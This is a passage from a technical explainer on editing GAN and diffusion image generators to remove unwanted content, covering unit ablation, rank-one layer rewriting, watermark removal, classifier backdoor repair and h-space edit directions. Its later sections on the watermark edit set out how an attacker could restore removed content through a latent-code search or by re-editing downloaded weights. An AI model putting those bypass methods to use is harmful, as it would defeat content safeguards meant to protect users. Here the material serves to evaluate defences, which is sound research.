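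This shows that removing an unwanted feature from a generator need not harm its pictures and can improve them. However, the team measured FID on 10,000 images chosen because the 20 units were highly active in them, so the gain over all images would be smaller. Defects are also a favourable case, because good photographs don't contain them and the generator needs no units to draw them. Harmful content is often realistic and present in the training data. In that respect, it is more like the watermarks that the same group later removed by changing a layer's weights.

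An automatic search for defects was less accurate than a manual one. The team ranked units by the FID of the images that most activated them, and only 10 of the 20 worst were among the 20 that people had picked.

### How reliable are the unit labels?

These results depend on finding the right units, and later research has cast doubt on the labels. A single unit often responds to several things that people see as unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists the 2020 paper among early work that assumed some units stand for one concept each, and reports that later studies found many units that do not.

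Network dissection can miss this because it gives each unit only its best label. Suppose a unit exceeds its cut-off at 100 positions, 50 on windows and 50 on ovens. If windows cover 200 positions in all, their IoU is 50/(100 + 200 − 50), or 20 percent, which is five times the minimum. If ovens score lower, the unit gets the label "window", and a developer who switches it off to remove windows may damage ovens as well.

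*GAN Dissection* describes a unit whose label may have depended on how many images were examined. The team asked people to name what they saw in the images that most activated each unit in a layer of the living-room generator. For 201 of the 512 units, at least half of the answers agreed on a word. Network dissection also gave a confident label to 154 of those units, and most raters accepted 149 of its labels as accurate. One of the five exceptions was a unit that people called "sofa" and the software called "ceiling". People had seen only the top 20 images, which mostly highlighted sofas, while the software had analyzed 1,000, in which ceilings were more common.

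People agreed on a name for each of the other 47 units, but the software did not label them confidently. One of them produced white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, and the segmentation network had no category for these. A search for units that draw harmful content would also fail to label those units unless its segmentation network had learned to mark that content.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, criticised the labels given to units in classifiers more directly. They examined the unit with the highest dissection score for "bus" in each of three networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other objects did, but the overlap was large. None of the units met an earlier standard for object detectors, which required buses to make up at least 75 percent of the 60 images that activated the unit most.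 Gale and colleagues said that the "impressively selective" units reported in GANs still needed the same kind of test. The finding that unit 314 missed many windows provides part of such a test for one unit.

IoU, the score used to choose the labels, has held up better. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a label fits a unit in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They deleted half of a concept's positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added as many false ones, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Most of the 18 failed at least one test, but IoU passed both.

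In one of their examples, a unit is active for pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not for pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. A common check is to ask whether a label fits the pictures that activate the unit. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three pictures. But the IoU is 1 for "pet" and only 0.5 for "animal", because the unit is inactive for three of the six animals.

A sound score can still lead to the wrong label if the sample is small. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) prove a limit on the error in a measured IoU. This limit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples in which the unit is active or the concept is present. By their formula, a search over 1,825 concepts needs about 14,000 such examples to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that every score is within 2 percentage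 points of its true value. That is the worst case, and fewer are often enough, but rare concepts are the hardest to label reliably. Yan and colleagues recommend giving each unit a set of possible labels instead of one.

Some units also respond to the absence of something. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier can recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout. If a generator had a unit that suppressed an object, a search for units whose activity overlaps with that object would miss it, and switching the unit off could make the object more common.

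One way to deal with polysemantic units is to split them. A unit's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and Bağcı and colleagues group a unit's most activating images by which of those outputs contributed most. If a unit computes 2a + 3b, where a is active for dogs and b for violins, they replace it with two subunits, 2a and 3b. The subunits add up to the original, so the network's behaviour does not change, but an experimenter can now switch off the violin part alone. Sparse autoencoders have a similar purpose but only approximate the original activations. Bağcı and colleagues tested their method on networks that interpret images rather than generate them.

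The causal tests suggest that an edit can work even if the unit's label is imperfect. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) disputed an earlier claim that highly selective units contribute little to a classifier. They removed one unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective units mainly hurts accuracy on the matching classes, but they do not think this makes the units object detectors.

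For a safeguard, the effect of switching off a unit matters more than the unit's label. Switching off the 20 tree units halved the trees, whatever else those units respond to. But a causal test covers only the outcomes measured. Bau and colleagues measured the trees and found the buildings intact, so they could have missed the loss of some rarer object. Researchers could check for this by using the segmentation network to count the pixels of all 335 object classes before and after the edit. Barez and colleagues also warn that even a confirmed cause may not give reliable control in a new setting.

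## How can one rule inside a trained generator be rewritten?

In the tests on churches, forcing the door units to activate almost never produced a door in the sky. According to MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, that result led David Bau, then a PhD student at MIT, to look for the part of the network that holds such a rule. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to change one rule by altering the weights of a single layer.

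A rule here is a link between a context and what the generator draws there, such as a pointed roof at the top of a tower. An edit to the rule applies to every image the model generates. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues say they want to edit rules to learn how a network organises its knowledge and to let people make models for which no training data exist. They do not mention preventing harm, but their experiment in removing watermarks resembles a test of a safeguard.

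Bau and colleagues allow changes in only one layer, and only in a direction that they calculate in advance. If they instead corrected a few generated images by hand and retrained all the weights to reproduce them, StyleGAN2 could fit those images without applying the correction to any others, because it has about 30 million weights.

### A layer as a memory

The calculation treats a layer as an associative memory, an idea that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson developed independently in the 1970s. The memory is a matrix W that stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key k and a value v. Multiplying W by a key retrieves its value: v = Wk.

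If the keys have length one and are all at right angles to one another, the memory can be exact. It is the sum

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

where each term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes a matrix of rank one. Multiplying this sum by k₁ gives v₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ is 1 and the products of k₁ with the other keys are zero.

In a generator, the key is the list of activations that enter a layer at one position in the image, and the value is the patch of activations that the layer produces around that position. If a layer has 512 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, each key has 512 numbers and each value has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304, so the weights form a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns. Arranging the weights this way does not change what the layer computes. Bau and colleagues found that a given key tends to match similar places in different images.

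At most 512 keys of this length can be at right angles to one another, and a generator probably needs to distinguish many more contexts than that. Its keys therefore overlap, and retrieving one value brings in parts of others. Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) prove in *TANSAR* that a memory that adds up its pairs, as in the sum above, can hold at most d(1 + ε²) pairs, where d is the length of each key and ε² is the average squared interference. With 512 numbers per key, storing 1,024 pairs would make the interference about as strong as the value itself.

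Kohonen's solution was to accept some error and choose the weights that make the total as small as possible:

W₀ = the W that minimises Σ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖²

Bau and colleagues hypothesize that a trained layer already has this property. Their main evidence is that edits derived from this hypothesis work.

### Deriving the edit

Put all the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values as the columns of V. The total error is then ‖V − WK‖². Setting its derivative to zero shows that the original weights satisfy

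W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ

Now suppose a user wants the key k∗ to retrieve a new value v∗. The new weights W₁ should keep the total error on the old pairs as small as possible while meeting the constraint v∗ = W₁k∗. The standard tool for this kind of problem, Lagrange multipliers, adds one unknown for each number in v∗. With these unknowns collected in a vector Λ, the condition becomes

W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. Writing C for KKᵀ gives (W₁ − W₀)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and therefore

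W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

The edit is thus a rank-one update, a column vector times a row vector. Substituting it into the constraint gives the remaining unknown:

Λ = (v∗ − W₀k∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Because V has dropped out, the developer doesn't need to know what the layer has stored. They only have to run the generator, collect keys and compute C, which can be reused for every later edit. The row vector C⁻¹k∗ depends only on the context the user wants to change, and the new content affects only Λ.

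The formula also shows what happens to every other key. The value for a key k moves in the same direction as the value for k∗, multiplied by

(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

This ratio is 1 for k∗ itself. Where it is zero, the edit has no effect.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose the layer has stored three keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and that W₀ is the identity matrix, so each key retrieves itself. Then

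C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and C⁻¹ = ⅓ × [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]

The user wants (1, 0) to retrieve (0, 1) instead. The row vector is C⁻¹k∗ = (2/3, −1/3). The required change in the value is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ is 2/3, so Λ = (−1.5, 1.5). The new weights are

W₁ = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]]

| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
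| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 |

The first key retrieves its new value exactly. The values for the other two stored keys also change, although only the first was meant to. The key (1, 2), which was not among the stored keys, keeps its value because it is at right angles to (2/3, −1/3).

A simpler update leaves out C⁻¹ and uses k∗ as the row vector. *SALVE* (2025) applies this version to an image classifier as a baseline for another method. In the example, it gives W₁ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. The key (0, 1) now keeps its value, but the value for (1, 1) becomes (0, 2). The squared errors on these two keys add up to 2, compared with 1 for the update with C⁻¹, which spreads the error over both keys.

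Some overlap between keys is necessary. A user who puts a hat on one horse wants hats on other horses too, so the edit has to affect similar keys. Abdulla and colleagues likewise say that in memories of facts, overlapping keys let an edit carry over to a reworded question but also cause the collateral damage.

### Applying the formula to a generator

A real layer does more than multiply by a matrix. It adds a constant, sets negative numbers to zero and rescales its channels, so there is no longer an exact formula for Λ. Bau and colleagues keep the row vector d = C⁻¹k∗ and search for the Λ that minimises

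‖v∗ − f(k∗; W₀ + Λdᵀ)‖

where f is everything the layer computes. In the layer described above, this leaves 2,304 numbers to adjust instead of about 1.2 million.

An object usually covers several positions, each with its own key, so the edit can use several row vectors at once, which raises its rank. The software lets all the layer's weights change for ten steps, discards any part of the change outside the permitted directions, and repeats this for about 2,000 steps.

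The user also has to choose a layer. The memory view relies on each patch of activations producing roughly the same content whatever surrounds it. To check this, the team rendered patches in isolation and used FID to compare them with patches of the same size cut from complete images. By this test, the most suitable layers were 6 to 11 in StyleGAN2 and the fourth onwards in PGGAN.

### Copy, paste and context

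Users specify the new rule by marking and editing generated images, without writing any vectors. To put hats on horses, a user first brushes over a hat on a rider in one image, and the activations there become the new value. The user then pastes the hat onto a horse's head in another image, which supplies the keys. Finally, the user marks the heads of a few other horses to show where the rule should apply.

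The software uses these last examples to choose the row vector. It rescales the keys so that the generator's keys as a whole vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction that the marked keys have most in common. With only one marked key, the result is again C⁻¹k∗, apart from its length. One edit takes about eight seconds on one graphics card. After the edit, the generator drew hats on horses of many shapes and poses, although the original model had never produced a horse with a hat.

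Software can make these choices too. *CreativeGAN* (Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari, 2021) used it to find unusual parts in generated pictures of bicycles and rewrite the generator to draw them more often, with five other bicycles as context. New handlebars left the rest of the bicycle almost unchanged. New frames often distorted the wheels slightly, which Rashad and colleagues attribute to entanglement between the two parts in the generator. An extreme frame left some bicycles without a saddle.

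### Domes, trees and smiles

Bau and colleagues measured three edits on 10,000 generated images each. Two edits made a church generator produce spires or trees instead of domes, and a segmentation network counted how many dome pixels had become the intended object. The third made a face generator replace closed lips with open-mouthed smiles, and a classifier counted the smiling faces.

To measure side effects, the team compared the rest of each image before and after the edit. The table gives the result in brackets as an LPIPS score, which measures how different two images look, with 0 meaning no difference. In the pixel-copying method, software finds matching points in two images and warps the new object into place, without changing the generator.

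| Method | Dome pixels turned into spires | Dome pixels turned into trees | Faces that smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, full method | 92.03% (0.02) | 48.65% (0.03) | 84.37% (0.04) |
| Rewriting, context from one image | 90.14% (0.04) | 39.72% (0.03) | 82.12% (0.05) |
| Rewriting, adjusting Λ directly | 80.03% (0.10) | 59.43% (0.13) | 87.44% (0.14) |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% (0.29) | 41.32% (0.45) | 90.94% (0.30) |
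| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.16% (0.36) | 10.16% (0.31) | 85.78% (0.40) |
| Copying pixels into each image | 69.99% (0.08) | 46.44% (0.09) | 94.81% (0.32) |
| No edit | – | – | 78.37% |

The full method had the smallest or joint-smallest side effects in all three tests, but it made the largest intended change only for spires. The smile edit was the weakest, reducing the share of faces that did not smile from about 22 percent to about 16 percent, or by only about a quarter. Allowing any direction within the layer produced more smiles, but paid raters judged those pictures more realistic than the full method's in only 6.8 percent of comparisons. A precise but incomplete edit may be ideal for making art, but a safeguard that missed three quarters of its cases would be of little use.

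The spire edit made the images somewhat less realistic. Raters preferred the unedited church in 63.8 percent of comparisons, but were almost evenly split on smiles. The tree edit was harder than the spire edit because churches in photographs often have spires but never have trees growing from their towers. It was also more constrained, since the team used a rank-one edit for trees and a rank-ten edit for spires.

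Later work by two of the same researchers suggests that fine-tuning all the weights may have done so badly in 2020 because there were too few varied examples, not because too many weights changed. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (Wang, Bau and Zhu, 2022), users changed the shapes of objects in up to ten images, for example by stretching a cat's ears. The researchers then made many variants of each example by keeping the latent code for the early layers, which control shape, and randomising it for the later layers, which control colour and texture. With these extra examples, training all the weights worked slightly better than a restricted edit to one layer. Restricted edits still take far less storage, about 0.6 megabytes instead of 60.

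Wang and colleagues also found that the 2020 method hardly altered shapes, even with an edit of rank 50, because its training objective is designed for copying and pasting. MIT News reported in 2020 that some other changes attempted by the team behind that method had failed and that some rules appeared to be "edit-proof".

### Reversing the link between windows and reflections

The edits above replace one object with another in the same place. Bau and colleagues also tried to change a relationship between distant parts of a picture. A PGGAN trained on kitchens had learned to draw reflections on shiny tables when there were windows, so switching on its window units also brightened the tabletops.

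The team generated 15 kitchens, each with and without windows, and a person marked the areas where the reflected light differed. They then searched for weights that would reverse this effect, making those areas dark when there was a window and bright when there was none. Every ten steps, they reduced the change in the weights to rank one. They searched each layer separately and kept the result from layer 6, which fitted best. In the edited generator, adding windows dimmed the reflections, and removing windows made the tables brighter.

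This shows that a rank-one change to one layer can reverse a learned relationship. It is weaker evidence for the memory formula, because the team found the direction by search instead of calculating it from a key. They reported the result with example pictures, so it is unclear how often the reversal worked or what else the edit changed.

### The same edit in image classifiers

Researchers have since applied this method to other networks. Most methods for editing facts in language models also treat layers as linear memories, according to *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025). Some methods for erasing concepts from diffusion models, such as UCE, solve a similar least-squares problem. Side effects are easier to count in experiments on image classifiers, because a classifier has right and wrong answers.

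In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras, Bau and colleagues (2021) edited a classifier that often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road with a snow texture, and changed the weights so that snow retrieved the value for road. The classifier then recognised several kinds of vehicle in snow more often, whereas fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. On 246 test images in which snow appeared for other reasons, such as pictures of skis, accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 percent, which is three fewer images classified correctly.

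In another test, a model labelled household objects "iPod" whenever a piece of paper with that word was stuck to them. One edit, which made the model treat the written word as a blank area, fixed every such error in the test.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, used the edit against backdoors, which an attacker can plant by adding mislabelled images to the training data. A small pattern in a picture then makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, the pattern worked 87.24 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues took one image with and without the pattern, and edited the weights so that the version with the pattern retrieved the values of the version without it. The attack's success rate fell to 1.61 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 69.05 to 66.77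 percent. With 20 pairs of images, the success rate was 0.12 percent and accuracy was 68.84 percent.

Part of the improvement came from choosing the layer separately for each case. With one pair of images, editing only the final layer gave a success rate of 3.01 percent. Yang and colleagues also show that an edit can disturb old associations when its key has a component that is missing from the keys used to compute C. A developer removing rare content from a generator could run into this problem if the random images used to compute C don't contain that content.

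The backdoor test is close to a real security problem, but the defenders already had an example of the pattern. The edit does not help anyone find an unknown backdoor.

### Removing watermarks

The church generator sometimes drew text across the middle or bottom of a picture, because some of its training photographs had watermarks from stock-photo agencies. Bau and colleagues compared two ways of removing this text. The first was to switch off units, as in *GAN Dissection*. They marked the text in ten generated images and found the 60 units that corresponded to it most closely. Bau (2020) says in a talk about the project, *Rewriting Generative Networks*, that these units are in the fifth layer.

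The second was a rank-one edit. The team used the same ten images as the context and, as the target, one image from which switching off 30 units had removed the watermark. They then counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 images from each version of the generator.

| Version of the generator | Marks in the middle | Marks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units switched off | 0 | 6 |
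| 60 units switched off | 0 | 4 |
| One rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Switching off 60 units also began to distort the churches. The rank-one edit left no visible marks, and the team judged that it changed little else, though they did not measure side effects in this test. The edit therefore worked better than switching off units, the method that had produced its target image. Switching off a unit affects everything that unit helps to draw, whereas the edit changes the layer's output mainly where the keys resemble those of the marked text.

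Other removals were less complete. A rank-three edit erased most eyeglasses from generated faces but left the side arms of some pairs and the distortion of skin seen through the lenses.

### Could someone bring the content back?

The watermark test is encouraging for safety because the edit is in the weights, where a user cannot simply switch it off. However, someone has to supply examples of the content to be removed. Ten images were enough for watermarks, which look much alike and appear in two places. Violence and nudity vary far more, and a person would have to look at such images to mark them. Other methods for removing features from GANs also need examples. In *Adapt then Unlearn* (Tiwary, Guha and Panda, 2023), for instance, the user first provides images that contain the unwanted feature.

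The count of zero also doesn't rule out occasional watermarks. If 1,000 random images contain none, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Bau and colleagues also ran StyleGAN2 with truncation, a common setting that here moved each w vector halfway towards the average before the generator produced the image. Truncation makes images more typical, so unusual ones that still had a watermark would have been less likely to appear.

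No one searched for latent codes that would bring the watermarks back, either. Moon, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, ran such a search on a different removal method. They found the latent direction for a feature, such as bangs in a face generator. They then retrained the generator so that a code with the feature would produce the picture the old generator made from the same code moved back along that direction. For the attack, they adjusted each of 10,000 codes in 50 small steps to raise a classifier's score for bangs. They used a second classifier, which was not part of the search, to count the pictures with bangs.

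| Generator | Images with bangs, random codes | Images with bangs, after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.54% | 14.28% |
| After removal | 0.96% | 5.54% |

The removal still helped under attack, but the edited generator produced bangs more often after the search than the original did without a search. The search also reduced image quality, raising the edited generator's FID from 24.00 to 38.39.

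Moon and colleagues also found side effects. Thirteen volunteers each marked the faces with glasses among 500 generated images, and the team used these labels to stop StyleGAN from generating glasses. The volunteers then compared pictures made from the same code before and after the edit, and in just 45 percent of cases they said that nothing else had changed. The team attributes the other changes to the entanglement of glasses with age.

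The formula for a rank-one edit suggests where an attacker could look, although Moon and colleagues did not attack an edit of this kind. The edit changes a key's value only to the extent that the key overlaps with C⁻¹k∗, which is why (1, 2) kept its old value exactly in the worked example. If some latent code produces a key that still retrieves the old watermark value but has little overlap with C⁻¹k∗, the watermark will reappear, because the later layers that draw it have not changed.

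Someone who has downloaded the edited generator and has an example of the old content could use the same method to write the old rule back in about eight seconds, without searching for such a code. Santurkar and colleagues warn more generally that direct editing could make it easier for attackers to introduce vulnerabilities into a model.

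## Where do diffusion models hold the meaning of an image?

Each edit to a GAN targeted either a code of 512 numbers or a layer that runs once per picture. A diffusion model may run the same network a thousand times to make one picture. Each run takes in a different noisy image and computes new activations, so the model could store the fact that a face is smiling in many more places.

The starting noise is the closest counterpart to a GAN's latent code, but for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels it consists of 196,608 numbers. If the sampler adds fresh noise at later steps, the full code includes that noise too. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (2024) compares this sequence of noise to a GAN's latent code but notes that the sequence lacks a convenient structure.

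The starting noise influences what the picture shows. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* gives a formula in which the strength of a feature in the final picture depends on how closely the starting noise lines up with that feature. *Beyond Randomness* (2025) reports better images when the noise already matches the intended subject. But latent directions are harder to find in the noise than in h-space. Haas and colleagues computed a smile direction by averaging the differences between smiling and unsmiling examples. A few labelled examples were enough in h-space, while a similar result in the starting noise took more than 200.

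### Splitting a denoising step in two

h-space comes from Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, who edited the activations inside the denoising network. That network was a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy image to a small grid over several layers and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry detail directly from the shrinking layers to the enlarging ones. The narrowest layer, where h-space lies, has 512 channels on a grid of 8 by 8 in the face generator that Haas and colleagues used, or 32,768 numbers at every step.

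To edit a picture this way, Kwon and colleagues had to change how the sampler uses the network's output. At step t, the noisy image x_t is a mixture of a clean image and noise. A number a_t between 0 and 1 sets the proportions, and it rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. The network predicts the noise ε, and the sampler subtracts it to get a predicted clean image:

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) ε) / √a_t

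The sampler then mixes some of the predicted noise back in, which gives the slightly cleaner image for the next step:

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} P_t + D_t, where D_t = √(1 − a_{t−1}) ε

D_t is the part that points back towards the noisy image. If an edit changes the predicted noise from ε to ε + Δ, the change appears in both parts with opposite signs, because the sampler subtracts the noise in P_t and adds it in D_t. For example, if a_t is 0.495 and a_{t−1} is 0.5, the edit changes the next image by −0.714Δ through P_t and +0.707Δ through D_t, which leaves −0.007Δ. Kwon and colleagues prove that this remainder is negligible whenever a_t changes little from one step to the next.

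The asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp) solves this by using the edited prediction in P_t and the original one in D_t. In the example, the edit then changes the next image by the full −0.714Δ, about 100 times as much as before. But the network has to run twice at each step, once with the edit and once without.

The proof covers only a single step, and the small changes that remain after each step can add up if they all go in the same direction. This may be why Haas and colleagues could edit pictures without the asymmetric process. They used the edited prediction in both parts of each step. With a larger shift, this produced very similar edits and required only one run of the network per step. The asymmetric process therefore amplifies edits in h-space but is not necessary for them.

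### Finding a shift and testing it

Kwon and colleagues describe an edit with two phrases, such as "face" and "smiling face". They train a small network to produce a shift Δh, which the sampler adds to the activations at the narrowest layer. The training rewards a shift when CLIP's vector for the picture moves in the same direction as its vector for the text, and penalises other changes to the picture. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed. Training on 1,000 images took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

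The sampler applies the shift only in the early steps, when the model determines the broad content. Steps count down from 1,000 to zero. Adding a smile required the shift until about step 513, while turning a photograph into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait required it until step 321.

The team tested whether these shifts behave like latent directions in a GAN. A shift fitted to make one person smile also made other people smile. Averaging the shifts for 20 images gave almost the same result as computing one for each image. Doubling a shift strengthened the change, and reversing its sign weakened the smile, although training had used only positive amounts. Adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" produced a face that looked both young and sad.

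A single shift averaged over all the editing steps also worked nearly as well as a separate one for each step. The match was weaker for subjects outside the training photographs, such as painting styles. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that, in a latent diffusion model, the h-space activations for different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels examined.

Shifts worked best in the eighth layer, the narrowest. They also worked in the seventh and ninth layers but were hard to tune there. Shifts in the first six layers hardly changed the picture, and shifts after the ninth caused severe distortions. Shifting the predicted noise directly, in P_t only, could change the image for which the shift was fitted, but the same shift distorted other images.

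Most of this evidence is example pictures, so it doesn't show how often a shift fails. The team also had 80 people compare Asyrp's edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. They preferred Asyrp in 95 percent of comparisons for ordinary changes to faces, 63 percent for changes outside the training photographs and 77 percent for churches. This is good evidence that Asyrp's edits look better, but the study didn't test whether one shift has the same effect on every image.

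Kwon and colleagues also turned celebrity faces into Neanderthals and churches into department stores without changing the model's weights, although the training photographs showed neither Neanderthals nor department stores. A developer therefore cannot assume that leaving something out of the training data will prevent a model from drawing it, at least if users can edit the model's activations. But Asyrp rarely changed a picture's overall style or the objects around the main subject, which would limit its use as a safeguard against unwanted content in the background.

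### Finding directions without a description

Haas and colleagues applied GANSpace's approach, principal component analysis, to h-space. They generated many random faces, saved the activations at every step and computed the principal components separately for each step. They then joined the first component from every step into one direction, the second into another, and so on. Several of these directions changed pose, age, gender or smile. Random directions of the same length changed little, and longer ones quickly ruined the picture.

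Principal components reflect how a whole collection of images varies, so they tend to miss small features such as closed eyes. To find those, Haas and colleagues measured how sensitive the network's output is to changes in h-space for one particular image. If h moves by a small vector v, the predicted noise changes by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix containing the rate of change of every output number with respect to every number in h. The team looked for the v that solves

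maximise ‖Jv‖² subject to v·v = 1

This has the same form as SeFa's problem, and the solutions are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ. SeFa used one weight matrix for every image, but J depends on the image and the step.

J would have about 6.4 billion entries for the face generator, so the team never computed it in full. Instead, they started with random vectors and repeatedly multiplied them by JᵀJ, which software can do without storing the matrix. Suppose JᵀJ stretched one direction ninefold and left another unchanged. A vector with equal parts of both, (1, 1), would become (9, 1) and then (81, 1), soon pointing almost entirely along the first direction, the one that matters most. To find several directions at once, the software also keeps the vectors at right angles to one another.

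Moving along the resulting directions opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. Each direction came from a single image but had a similar effect on others. A user could also mark part of the image and search for the directions that changed that part most.

Both methods worked less well on churches and bedrooms, where the directions were harder to interpret. The face photographs were all aligned the same way, so a given position in the grid usually covered the same part of a face. Many harmful images vary more than these photographs, so a search for unlabelled directions in them would probably also work less well.

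In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a set of directions instead. A second network was given the image before and after a shift and had to predict which direction had caused the change and how large the shift was. This encourages directions with distinct effects, but the first attempts turned every image into a fixed, meaningless pattern that was easy to recognise. Adding a discriminator, like the one in a GAN, prevented this. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) takes directions from the eigenvectors of the model's self-attention weights, as SeFa does with a GAN's weights, so it needs no training or sample images.

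### What h-space leaves out

To test how much of a picture h-space determines, Haas and colleagues generated two faces and swapped their h-space activations at every step, keeping the starting noise and all later noise the same. The swap exchanged broad features such as gender but left the backgrounds in place. The enlarging half of the U-Net also receives information through the skip connections, which the swap did not replace directly. A safeguard that edits only h-space would therefore miss anything harmful that reaches the picture through those connections.

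Attributes are also entangled in h-space. Haas and colleagues used a classifier to find directions for five attributes, then removed the overlaps by projection, as InterFaceGAN does. They edited 100 random faces at a time and used CLIP to measure how much each attribute changed. The table shows two of the five edits.

| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original direction | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
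| Glasses, after projection | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original direction | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, after projection | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The original glasses direction changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. Projection removed most of the unwanted change in age and gender, but the effect on hats more than doubled. Projection barely reduced the age direction's effect on glasses. Similarly, in StyleGAN, an age edit still added glasses after projection. CLIP's scores are a rough guide to what changed, since CLIP might misclassify one accessory as another.

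### Comparing thousands of prompts

The methods described so far find a few directions, and someone has to label each one or supply a description or classifier for it. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, start from prompts instead. They give Stable Diffusion a prompt and use the resulting h-space activations as the prompt's vector. They can then compare any two prompts by the angle between their vectors, without training anything for each concept.

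Ordinary activations were too noisy for this and varied too much from step to step. This is consistent with Kwon and colleagues' finding that the shift needed for an edit was similar across steps, since the activations themselves can still vary. Zeng and colleagues therefore add extra weights that let the generator predict a finished image in a single step, and they record h-space during that step.

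One test for gender bias compares the vector for a prompt such as "a doctor" with the vectors for "a female doctor" and "a male doctor". The measure is the cosine distance to the female version minus the distance to the male version, so a positive number means the plain prompt is closer to the male version. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the result was 0.0470 for pilots and −0.0003 for teachers. CLIP classified 2 percent of the generated pilots and 58 percent of the generated teachers as female.

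The ranking was less reliable between those extremes. Doctors scored slightly higher than chefs (0.0170 against 0.0138), which should mean fewer women among the doctors, but 45 percent of the generated doctors were women, compared with 12 percent of the chefs. The method can therefore identify the strongest biases but cannot replace counting images.

The scores did not depend heavily on wording. Across professions, scores using "man" and "woman" had a correlation of 0.92 with those using "male" and "female". The correlation was lower for first names (0.85) and titles such as "Ms." (0.72), perhaps because a name also suggests an age or a region.

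The team also grouped the vectors for 24,700 captions of food photographs, to look for patterns nobody had thought to test. The dishes in one group had only their square plates in common, and another group contained dishes on rectangular plates. Asian and Western soups appeared in different parts of a two-dimensional map of the vectors. The map is weaker evidence because it was made with t-SNE, which preserves close neighbours better than distances between groups.

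Vectors from prompts can also edit images. Adding the vector for a portrait of a woman and subtracting the one for a portrait of a man turned a generated king into a queen. Some safeguards similarly add a learned safety vector to h-space.

### Should an edit follow a straight line or a curve?

All these edits add a vector to h, which moves it in a straight line and can change its length. If h is (10, 0) and the edit adds (0, 5), the length grows from 10 to about 11.2. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GeoNaviDiff* that this causes visible defects, because the length of h is normally correlated with the size of the activations in the skip connections, and the edit breaks that link. They take this argument from Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, who combined the h-space features of two images to put the content of one into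 the other.

Sun and colleagues therefore rotate h instead. Let r be its length, p the vector h/r and u a vector of length one at right angles to p. Rotating by an angle θ gives

h' = r(p cos θ + u sin θ)

In the example, a rotation of 0.5 radians gives (8.8, 4.8), which still has a length of 10. The point moves along the surface of a sphere, and the edit's strength is the angle of rotation.

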